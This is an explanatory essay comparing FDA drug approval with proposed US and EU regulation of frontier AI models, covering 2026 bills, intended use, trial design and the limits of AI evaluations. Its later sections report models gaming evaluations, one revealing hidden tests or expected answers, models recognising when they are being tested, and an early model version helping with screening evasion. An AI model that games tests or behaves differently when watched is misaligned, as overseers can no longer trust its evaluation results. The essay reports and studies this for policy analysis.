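In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority, but would have to go to a federal court and prove its case there.

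This puts the burden of proof on the government, as the 1906 drug law did. Kelsey could not have stopped thalidomide on those terms, because she had no evidence of birth defects to show a court. The 17 affected births the FDA later counted in the United States would also have been well below 50.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would not have to defer to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model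 because of catastrophic risk.

Critics also objected to the evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The department would have no power to prevent this by setting standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but the FDA's staff check the results.

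The draft still has a reasonable argument behind it. The government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market a few months earlier, and that could easily lead a company to value an independent judge. Hashim sees the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch, but a court hearing would also protect other developers from officials who disliked them. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to rewrite the part on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

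Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further a month later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The laws would also require a wait before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

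### The bills of December 2026

Three serious bills on frontier models were under discussion by 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally joined her on the new version.

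All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike most of the earlier proposals, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | By winning a court order |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |
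| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By withholding the approval that every covered model needs |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly amounts to premarket approval, because a covered model could not be sold until the regulator approved it. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, but the Commerce Secretary's role would be to block releases. That sounds closer to the 1938 drug law, under which a company could sell a drug unless the government objected. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because products it doesn't get to are released under a blocking rule but delayed under an approval rule.

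Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models themselves, including those intended only for a company's internal use. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require human oversight of its research. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through actions that nobody intended. The main drawback is that, although the power to issue emergency orders would apply almost at once, most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which developers could release several generations of models.

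None of these bills is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which the Democrats will control.

### What prompted each reform

The drug disasters of 1937 and 1962 each had victims and a known cause, and each time Congress had a bill it could use. After the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, it required a safety review before sale. After thalidomide, it required proof of effectiveness, tightened control of trials and ended automatic approval.

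In the spring of 2026 the White House was responding to the ability of Mythos, an AI model, to exploit flaws in software that everybody relies on, although the model had not caused a disaster. The result was a voluntary review, which suited this problem better than it would have suited a poisonous medicine. The skill that lets an attacker exploit a flaw also lets a defender find and repair it, so a few weeks of early access can be useful even if the developer then releases the model unchanged. Early access to Elixir Sulfanilamide would have achieved nothing unless the FDA could also have stopped its sale.

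Concerns about an AI model's capabilities are easier to dismiss than deaths. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, one source said the ceremony in May was cancelled because the order was "just something doomers wanted". After the elixir deaths, by contrast, even the medicine makers' lawyer accepted the need for tests before sale.

Members of Congress wrote bills even though no disaster had occurred, and the bills became stricter during the year. Obernolte and Trahan had a draft ready in June that relied largely on transparency and audits, and by December Schiff was proposing compulsory approval. Between the two proposals, AI agents acted outside their developers' control in a series of incidents, and people in the industry issued public warnings. In September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gave both as reasons to legislate.

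It is too early to conclude that Congress will act only after people have died. Roosevelt signed the 1938 Act more than eight months after doctors in Tulsa reported the first deaths, and only seven months have passed since Hassett compared AI models to drugs. So far, though, every federal restriction on the release of a frontier model has come from the executive branch. Trump could revoke his order as easily as he revoked Biden's, without the act of Congress needed to repeal the 1938 Act's rule on new drugs.

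## Intended use and general-purpose models

An FDA for AI would have to decide what it was approving. For drugs, that depends on intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers a product, as shown by the product's label and the maker's claims and conduct. The maker's evidence has to cover only that purpose. But a single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and its users decide what to use it for.

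### How intended use makes a product a drug

The U.S. Code defines drugs largely by purpose. The definition includes articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". The same substance can therefore be a drug or a food, depending on how somebody sells it. In 1963 a court held that honey was a drug because its seller claimed it cured various diseases.

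Under section 201.128 of the FDA's regulations, intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. Officials can infer this intent from what the sellers say, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. In the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), the FDA explains that if only advertising claims counted, a seller could escape the law by making no such claims or by lying.

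In one case, sellers of synthetic marijuana labelled it as incense and "not for human consumption", but the court still treated it as a drug. In another, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert. The balloons had no labels, but the court reasoned that buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. In a third, a man sold DXM, an ingredient of some cough medicines, for recreational use, and five of his customers died within four months. Prosecutors could not use the narcotics laws because DXM was not a controlled substance, but he went to prison for selling a misbranded drug.

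Under the rule, a company doesn't intend a new use of an approved drug merely because it knows that health care providers prescribe the drug for that use. But a distributor can create a new intended use by selling a product for a different purpose, and must then supply suitable labelling.

### Safe for a stated use

A drug's intended use determines most of what goes into its application, including the trial population, the dose, the comparison and the acceptable side effects. For example, the FDA approved minoxidil tablets in 1979 for severe high blood pressure that other drugs had failed to control. The tablets can cause fluid to build up around the heart, but this risk may be acceptable for a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously high. In 1988 the FDA approved a liquid form for baldness. The trial participants were healthy apart from hair loss, and the researchers counted hairs to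 compare the liquid with one that contained no minoxidil. Very little of the drug could be allowed to reach the blood, because hardly anyone would risk heart damage to regrow hair.

A drug's intended uses also determine what its label must include. Under the eCFR's *Drugs; adequate directions for use*, a section of the FDA's regulations, directions can be inadequate if they omit any intended use or the usual dose for each.

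A drug that is "safe" under the U.S. Code is safe only for the use on its label, so the FDA could approve thalidomide for leprosy patients after keeping it off the market as a sleeping pill. A regulator that had to decide whether a frontier model was safe, without specifying a use, would face a question that the FDA does not have to answer about drugs.

### Off-label use

Once a drug is on the market, doctors can prescribe it for purposes the FDA has not approved. This is called off-label use, and it is common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that it accounted for 21% of prescriptions for a group of common drugs, and that 73% of this use had little or no scientific support.

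Off-label use is lawful because Congress gave the FDA power over the companies that sell drugs, while the states license doctors and oversee the practice of medicine. It is often valuable, and Kim (2026) points out in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that it is sometimes the only way to treat groups such as children, whom researchers may be unable to include in trials. But doctors can also seriously misuse it. Kim describes one who prescribed Adderall, a stimulant approved for attention deficit disorder, to about 800 children for weight loss.

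Companies generally may not promote off-label uses, because promotion is evidence that they intend a use the FDA has not approved. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting an antidepressant for children. But that same year a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction on free speech grounds, so it is unclear how far the government can punish truthful off-label promotion.

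Doctors, patients and insurers also restrain off-label use. Doctors are trained and can lose their licences, patients can sue them, and insurers may refuse to pay. Carpenter and Ezell call the insurance market a de facto regulator, since insurers usually pay only for listed products from recognised providers. Radley and colleagues' figures suggest that these checks do not ensure good evidence for off-label uses, but the checks do mean that someone with expertise usually decides whether a patient gets the drug.

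Off-label use is the closest parallel in drug law to the use of a general-purpose model. In both cases users find purposes that the regulator never examined, and banning them all would sacrifice many benefits. But an off-label drug has been through trials for at least one use, and Kim notes that the safe doses established in those trials partly protect off-label patients too. A model that gives good tax advice may still be dangerous when asked about chemistry, and it has no equivalent of a safe dose that would apply to both subjects.

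AI models also usually have no equivalent of the prescriber. Anybody with an internet connection can use a public model for something new, and no insurer has to agree to pay. A bad off-label prescription mainly harms the patient, who knows which doctor to sue, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers harms strangers who may never learn that a model was involved.

A drug company cannot watch what happens in each doctor's office, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The developer loses this control if it publishes the model's weights.

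### A coding assistant that can find vulnerabilities

Suppose a developer applies for approval to sell a model as a coding assistant, with a proposed label that says it helps professional programmers write and correct software. A trial could give the model to one group of programmers and not to another, then compare how much working code each group produces and how many errors remain. The model does well in the trial, but like Mythos, it is also very good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit.

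It isn't clear whether the drug rule would make hacking an intended use of this product. The developer knows that some customers will use the model for attacks, but for an approved drug, such knowledge alone would not establish an intended use. However, that exception covers use by state-licensed health care providers, so it may not extend to hackers. If the developer advertised on a criminal forum and labelled the model "for research only", the case would look much more like those of the incense and the laughing gas.

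An ordinary developer would not do that. The model's design would also be weak evidence of intent, because a defender and an attacker might paste in the same open-source code and ask the same question about its weaknesses.

A regulator that considered only the stated use would approve the model without examining how attackers could use it. If it considered every foreseeable use instead, it would have to examine almost everything the model could do, and the stated use would no longer narrow the review.

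Customers may also change the model after approval. One might connect it to tools that scan networks and run programs, and another might fine-tune it on records of past break-ins. Under a rule like the one for drug distributors, a company that sold either version for a new purpose would be responsible for that purpose. This seems sensible, but the rule would not cover an attacker who altered the model for private use.

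Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator needs comparable products in order to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they took the same molecule. If customers have altered a model in hundreds of ways, it is hard to know whether a failure in one version is likely in the others. Conversely, a new model that is nearly identical to an approved one might not need a separate review.

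### The FDA's record with AI devices

The FDA already applies intended use when it reviews medical devices that use AI. Kim counts 1,247 such devices authorised, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* gives a newer total of more than 1,500. The agency authorised 18 such devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024.

About 96% of the 1,247 (1,195) went through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. This test is much easier than the one for a new drug.

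Kim argues that the process does not suit AI, because it sorts devices by purpose and mostly ignores how they work. Software that uses a neural network to mark the boundaries of organs can fall into the same category as software that adjusts an image's brightness. A program that analyses snoring and one that assesses strokes are both in the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. Kim traced the predicates of one AI program, which assesses breast density, back to 1991 and found that many did not use AI.

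Neural networks with similar designs also do not reliably behave alike. Kim cites a study in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model after resetting only its final layer to random values. The resulting models differed in accuracy by tens of percentage points.

The FDA can demand performance data when it thinks a comparison requires them, so Kim goes too far in calling the process rubber-stamping. Still, a predicate that works in a completely different way is weak evidence that a neural network is safe. The FDA's record shows that a regulator can make many decisions about AI when each product has a single use, but it is less reassuring about the quality of those decisions.

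Even a tool with a narrow intended use can end up being used for something else. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke alerts doctors to scans that may show a stroke, so that they read those scans first. It is not meant to diagnose strokes. Kim suggests that doctors who find the alerts reliable could gradually start treating them as diagnoses, which would be an off-label use that nobody had consciously chosen.

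The FDA has a better answer for updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

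Such a plan would suit a developer that regularly retrains a model for the same purpose. It would do little about changes that customers make or new abilities that the developer did not expect.

### Devices built on language models

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a program that helps adults manage their insulin, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The company describes it as the first cleared software in which patients deal directly with a large language model. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* explains that one part of the program talks to patients and records their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, while the other carries out dosing instructions that a physician has set. The company had given the model a narrow enough job that the FDA could clear UpDoc through the 510(k) process without deciding whether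 a language model could be trusted to choose a dose of insulin.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health two weeks after that clearance and says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, wrote that generative AI had largely escaped FDA oversight until then, but that professional use of the new product could bring OpenAI within the agency's reach. A model that will discuss almost any disease may face less review than one that records a diabetic's meals. The disclaimer is not legally decisive, just as the "not for human consumption" label on the incense was not, but the FDA would have to choose to challenge it.

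In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA would evaluate the finished product for its intended use. The agency would judge the risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. It is also considering a competence test modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Covington points out that the FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as medical devices.

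Many device makers use another company's model. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the model can affect, for example, which questions the device refuses to answer, yet the device maker may have little access to information about it. To address this, the FDA has suggested a voluntary master file. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing that information.

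Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, and each device maker would still have to justify its own device. A developer might also update the model while devices that depend on it were in use. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Contracts and technical controls could help. But medical devices are a small part of a large AI developer's business, so the developer may have little reason to file information voluntarily or delay an update for those devices.

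Comments closed on 19 October. Covington thinks that a formal policy could still be months or years away.

### Applications, computing power or named dangers

A regulator could approve each application of a general-purpose model separately, as the FDA does for drugs. For a program that screens job applicants, for example, it could define the users, what to compare the program with and an acceptable error rate. The companies that build applications would still often know too little about the underlying model, although a compulsory master file would help. A more basic problem is that a general chatbot has no particular application to approve. This approach would also miss some of the worst uses, such as hacking services sold to criminals, because nobody would apply for approval of them.

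A regulator could instead approve the model itself once its training exceeds a certain amount of computation. This is easy to apply because the developer can estimate the amount before training starts. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. For a model with 100 billion weights, that gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations with 15 trillion fragments and just over 10²⁵ with 17 trillion. If the threshold were 10²⁵, only the second model would need approval, though it would probably be hardly more dangerous than the first.

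Carpenter and Ezell note that critics find such definitions too broad for some systems and too narrow for others. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to submit a model, but not whether the regulator should approve it. A threshold based on capability would be closer to the actual risk, but somebody would have to test the model to know whether the rule applied. An overall score would also not distinguish a model that excels at mathematics from one that excels at hacking.

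The regulator could also review models only for named dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would then have a definite question to answer and would not have to examine every harmless use. The Controlled Substances Act similarly restricts drugs according to their potential for abuse, whatever purpose is on the label, and doctors need a separate federal registration to prescribe them. Opioids are both useful and dangerous, and the law deals with this partly by controlling who can supply them.

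A regulator could treat the coding assistant the same way. It could let the public use a version that refuses most requests to develop attacks, and limit the full version to security teams whose identity the developer has checked. This would work only as long as the refusals were hard to get around and the weights stayed private.

A list covers only the dangers that somebody has put on it. DXM was not on the list of controlled substances when it killed five people. A review for named dangers would also not test whether a model gave sound medical advice. The most workable arrangement is probably to use a computing threshold to determine which models need a review for named dangers, and to require separate approval for sensitive applications such as medicine.

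### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already separates applications from models. It defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is close to the American idea of intended use, but depends more on the provider's own words.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their purpose, and the uses it lists include recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses the provider can do this check itself, so the check is not premarket approval. A company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool takes on the provider's duties, much as an American drug distributor takes on new duties when it sells a product for a new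 purpose.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the model's intended use. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

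The second set of rules is useful in cases like the coding assistant. Writing software is not a high-risk purpose under the Act, so few of the rules on applications would apply to the model. But if its training had used enough computation, the developer would have to consider whether the model could help attackers.

The rules still leave a gap for fine-tuning. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. A company could make the model much better at hacking with a thousandth of that amount and stay below the threshold.

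The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were also originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties would start as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and as late as August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

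## Trial endpoints and AI evaluations

A drug's sponsor has to show that the drug works for its intended use. A controlled trial gives a yes-or-no answer to whether patients who took the drug did better on the endpoint than patients who didn't, by more than chance would explain. Most AI evaluations, by contrast, measure a stand-in for the harm people fear, and models can often distinguish tests from real use.

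### From a use to a yes or no

Suppose that 15% of patients with some disease relapse within a year on the standard treatment, and a sponsor believes its drug would reduce this to 10%. A trial can test this by randomly assigning patients to the new drug or to a control group that gets the standard treatment. Random assignment stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards the new drug, and it tends to make the groups alike even in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

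The sponsor names the endpoint, relapse within a year, before the trial starts. If the sponsor could choose afterwards among 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, a useless drug would show a significant difference on at least one of them 64% of the time.

The sponsor also has to decide how many patients to enrol. A standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

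Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected relapse rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, counting false alarms in both directions. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so a drug that works as well as the sponsor expects would succeed in four trials out of five. For relapse rates of 15% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people per group.

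Trials need far more people to detect smaller differences. A trial would need about 2,500 people per group to tell a rate of 12.5% from one of 10%, and about 235,000 per group to detect a side effect that doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, which is why trials miss rare harms.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

When an outcome would take too long to observe, researchers may use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for it, such as tumour size in place of survival. In 1992, after pressure from AIDS patients, the FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A sponsor can sell such a drug if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must then run further trials, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't confirm the benefit.

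Surrogate endpoints worked well for the HIV drug indinavir. The FDA approved it in 1996 because it reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood and raised their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A year later, a trial with more than 1,100 patients compared two older drugs with and without indinavir. Of the patients who took indinavir, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. The surrogates had predicted the benefit correctly, and patients had not had to wait for the longer trial to get the drug.

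Two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, show how a surrogate endpoint can mislead. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Both drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial included about 1,500 survivors whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Researchers randomly assigned them to stay on the drugs or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

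The irregular heartbeats predicted death, but that wasn't enough to make them a valid surrogate. A surrogate is valid only if treatments that improve it also improve the outcome, and the only way to find out is to run trials that measure both. In 2008, the FDA approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, a surrogate for survival. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011.

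### AI in breast cancer screening

Some AI products suit a controlled trial very well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

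Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without raising more false alarms. An early analysis also found that their reading work fell by 44%, according to ecancer.

The trial's primary endpoint was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings, rather than the detection rate that most people quote. The detection rate is a surrogate, since some of the extra cancers found might have grown too slowly ever to hurt anyone. Interval cancers are also a stand-in for deaths, but they are closer to what matters because they include cancers that the screening should have caught.

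The researchers ran a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether AI increased the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, not whether AI reduced it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was below 1.20, so AI met the trial's standard for non-inferiority.

ecancer reported that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%, which goes further than the data do. The difference was only about 82 women against 93, and chance could easily explain it. By the formula above, a trial would need nearly 590,000 women per group to reliably detect a difference that small.

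The trial was possible because the software did one task, hospitals already had a standard way of doing that task, and doctors could check within about two years which cancers the screening had missed. Even so, the last women joined in December 2022 and the main results did not come out until January 2026. A frontier developer would have replaced its model several times in that period.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

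Designing a trial for a danger is much harder. Many people fear that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 could search the internet but not use language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to catch dangerous requests.

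The primary endpoint was completing three laboratory tasks that resemble the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Experts and professional forecasters also overestimated success, with predictions of 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling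 of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, roughly one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require about 400 people per group.

Other results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fixed endpoint is supposed to prevent people from choosing the result that suits them, but here they could still quote the endpoint to call the models safe or the intermediate steps to call them dangerous.

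A regulator that used such trials would have to define a pass carefully, because a small trial is likely to miss a real effect. This hurts a sponsor trying to prove that a drug works but helps a developer trying to prove that a model adds no danger. The regulator could avoid this problem by following the Swedish design, setting the largest increase in success it would tolerate and requiring the developer to rule out anything greater. On the primary endpoint, Hong and colleagues could not rule out that AI multiplied success by 2.6, so the models would have failed any test with a margin as strict as the Swedish one.

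The endpoint also covered only part of the danger. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so success would not have shown that they could make a weapon. But they were beginners using models from mid-2025, and a trained biologist with a model from late 2026 might get much more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

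### What an evaluation stands for

An eight-week laboratory trial for every new model would be slow and expensive, so developers rely mainly on automated evaluations, such as sets of expert questions or simulated tasks. These are like surrogate endpoints in drug trials. Developers use a high score on biology questions as a proxy for practical help in a laboratory, and that help as a proxy for a greater chance of an attack.

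Hong and colleagues provide rare evidence on the first of these links, and the link looks weak. Leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks in 2025, yet they gave beginners modest help at most. Beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer, and text is a poor way to learn some manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In this case the surrogate overstated the danger, but an evaluation could also understate it, for instance by testing a model without tools that a real attacker would use.

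Nobody has validated the link between practical help from an AI model and an attack. Accelerated approval works for drugs because researchers can count deaths in a later trial, but no researcher could run a trial with an epidemic as its endpoint. The sponsor of an AI model could therefore never complete the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires.

Such evidence can be indirect, as in the biology tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In one, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it redesigned the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In a third, it had to invent new methods of computational biology. OpenAI calls this test "a useful proxy" for scientific creativity, which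 could lead to threats that are hard to foresee. These may be sensible things to measure, but it is hard to say what score on any of them should keep a model off the market.

Evaluations of hacking give stronger evidence of danger than evaluations of biology knowledge, so a regulator could more easily justify refusing a model over its hacking ability. A model that finds an unknown flaw in real software and works out how to exploit it has already done much of what an attacker would want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, describes the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability in roughly these terms. Attacks are also common enough for researchers to check whether models with higher scores lead to more of them.

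### How much depends on the tester

Careless staff can spoil a drug trial, but a drug's effect doesn't depend on their skill at eliciting it. A language model, by contrast, may fail at a task with one set of instructions and succeed with another, or with better tools or more attempts. If testers find a dangerous ability, that is good evidence that the model has it, but if they find none, they may simply not have tried hard enough.

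The rules for scoring can matter just as much. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For example, it found ways to reveal a hidden set of tests or the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

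| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a law had required approval above, say, 50 hours, whether it applied to the model would have depended on the scoring rule. The regulator could set that rule in advance, as the FDA does with endpoints, but it would have to foresee how models might cheat. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

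Outside testers also have little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its September assessment and tested the model on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI did not change the conclusions but warns the public not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

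Short tests can still be useful. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that lasted less than three weeks. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, asked an early version of the model for help in evading screening, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, and the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have noticed the weakness, but the weakness left the filters as the only barrier. FDA premarket review can similarly lead a company to fix a problem before release. A stricter test of the new model would use requests that OpenAI had not seen, since a developer can fix the behaviour on a particular test without fixing it in general.

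### Models that recognise tests

Patients and doctors can behave differently because a drug is being tested, so researchers try to keep them from knowing who received it. The drug itself works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI system may detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise a test. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and used several questions to find out whether each model thought each record came from a test. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

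This does not prove that models notice tests when nobody asks them. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity, so the models carry this information whether or not they mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as cited in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks future models in the series will always recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

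Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys experiments with conflicting results. When researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Other researchers added or removed written reasoning about being tested and found that this had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

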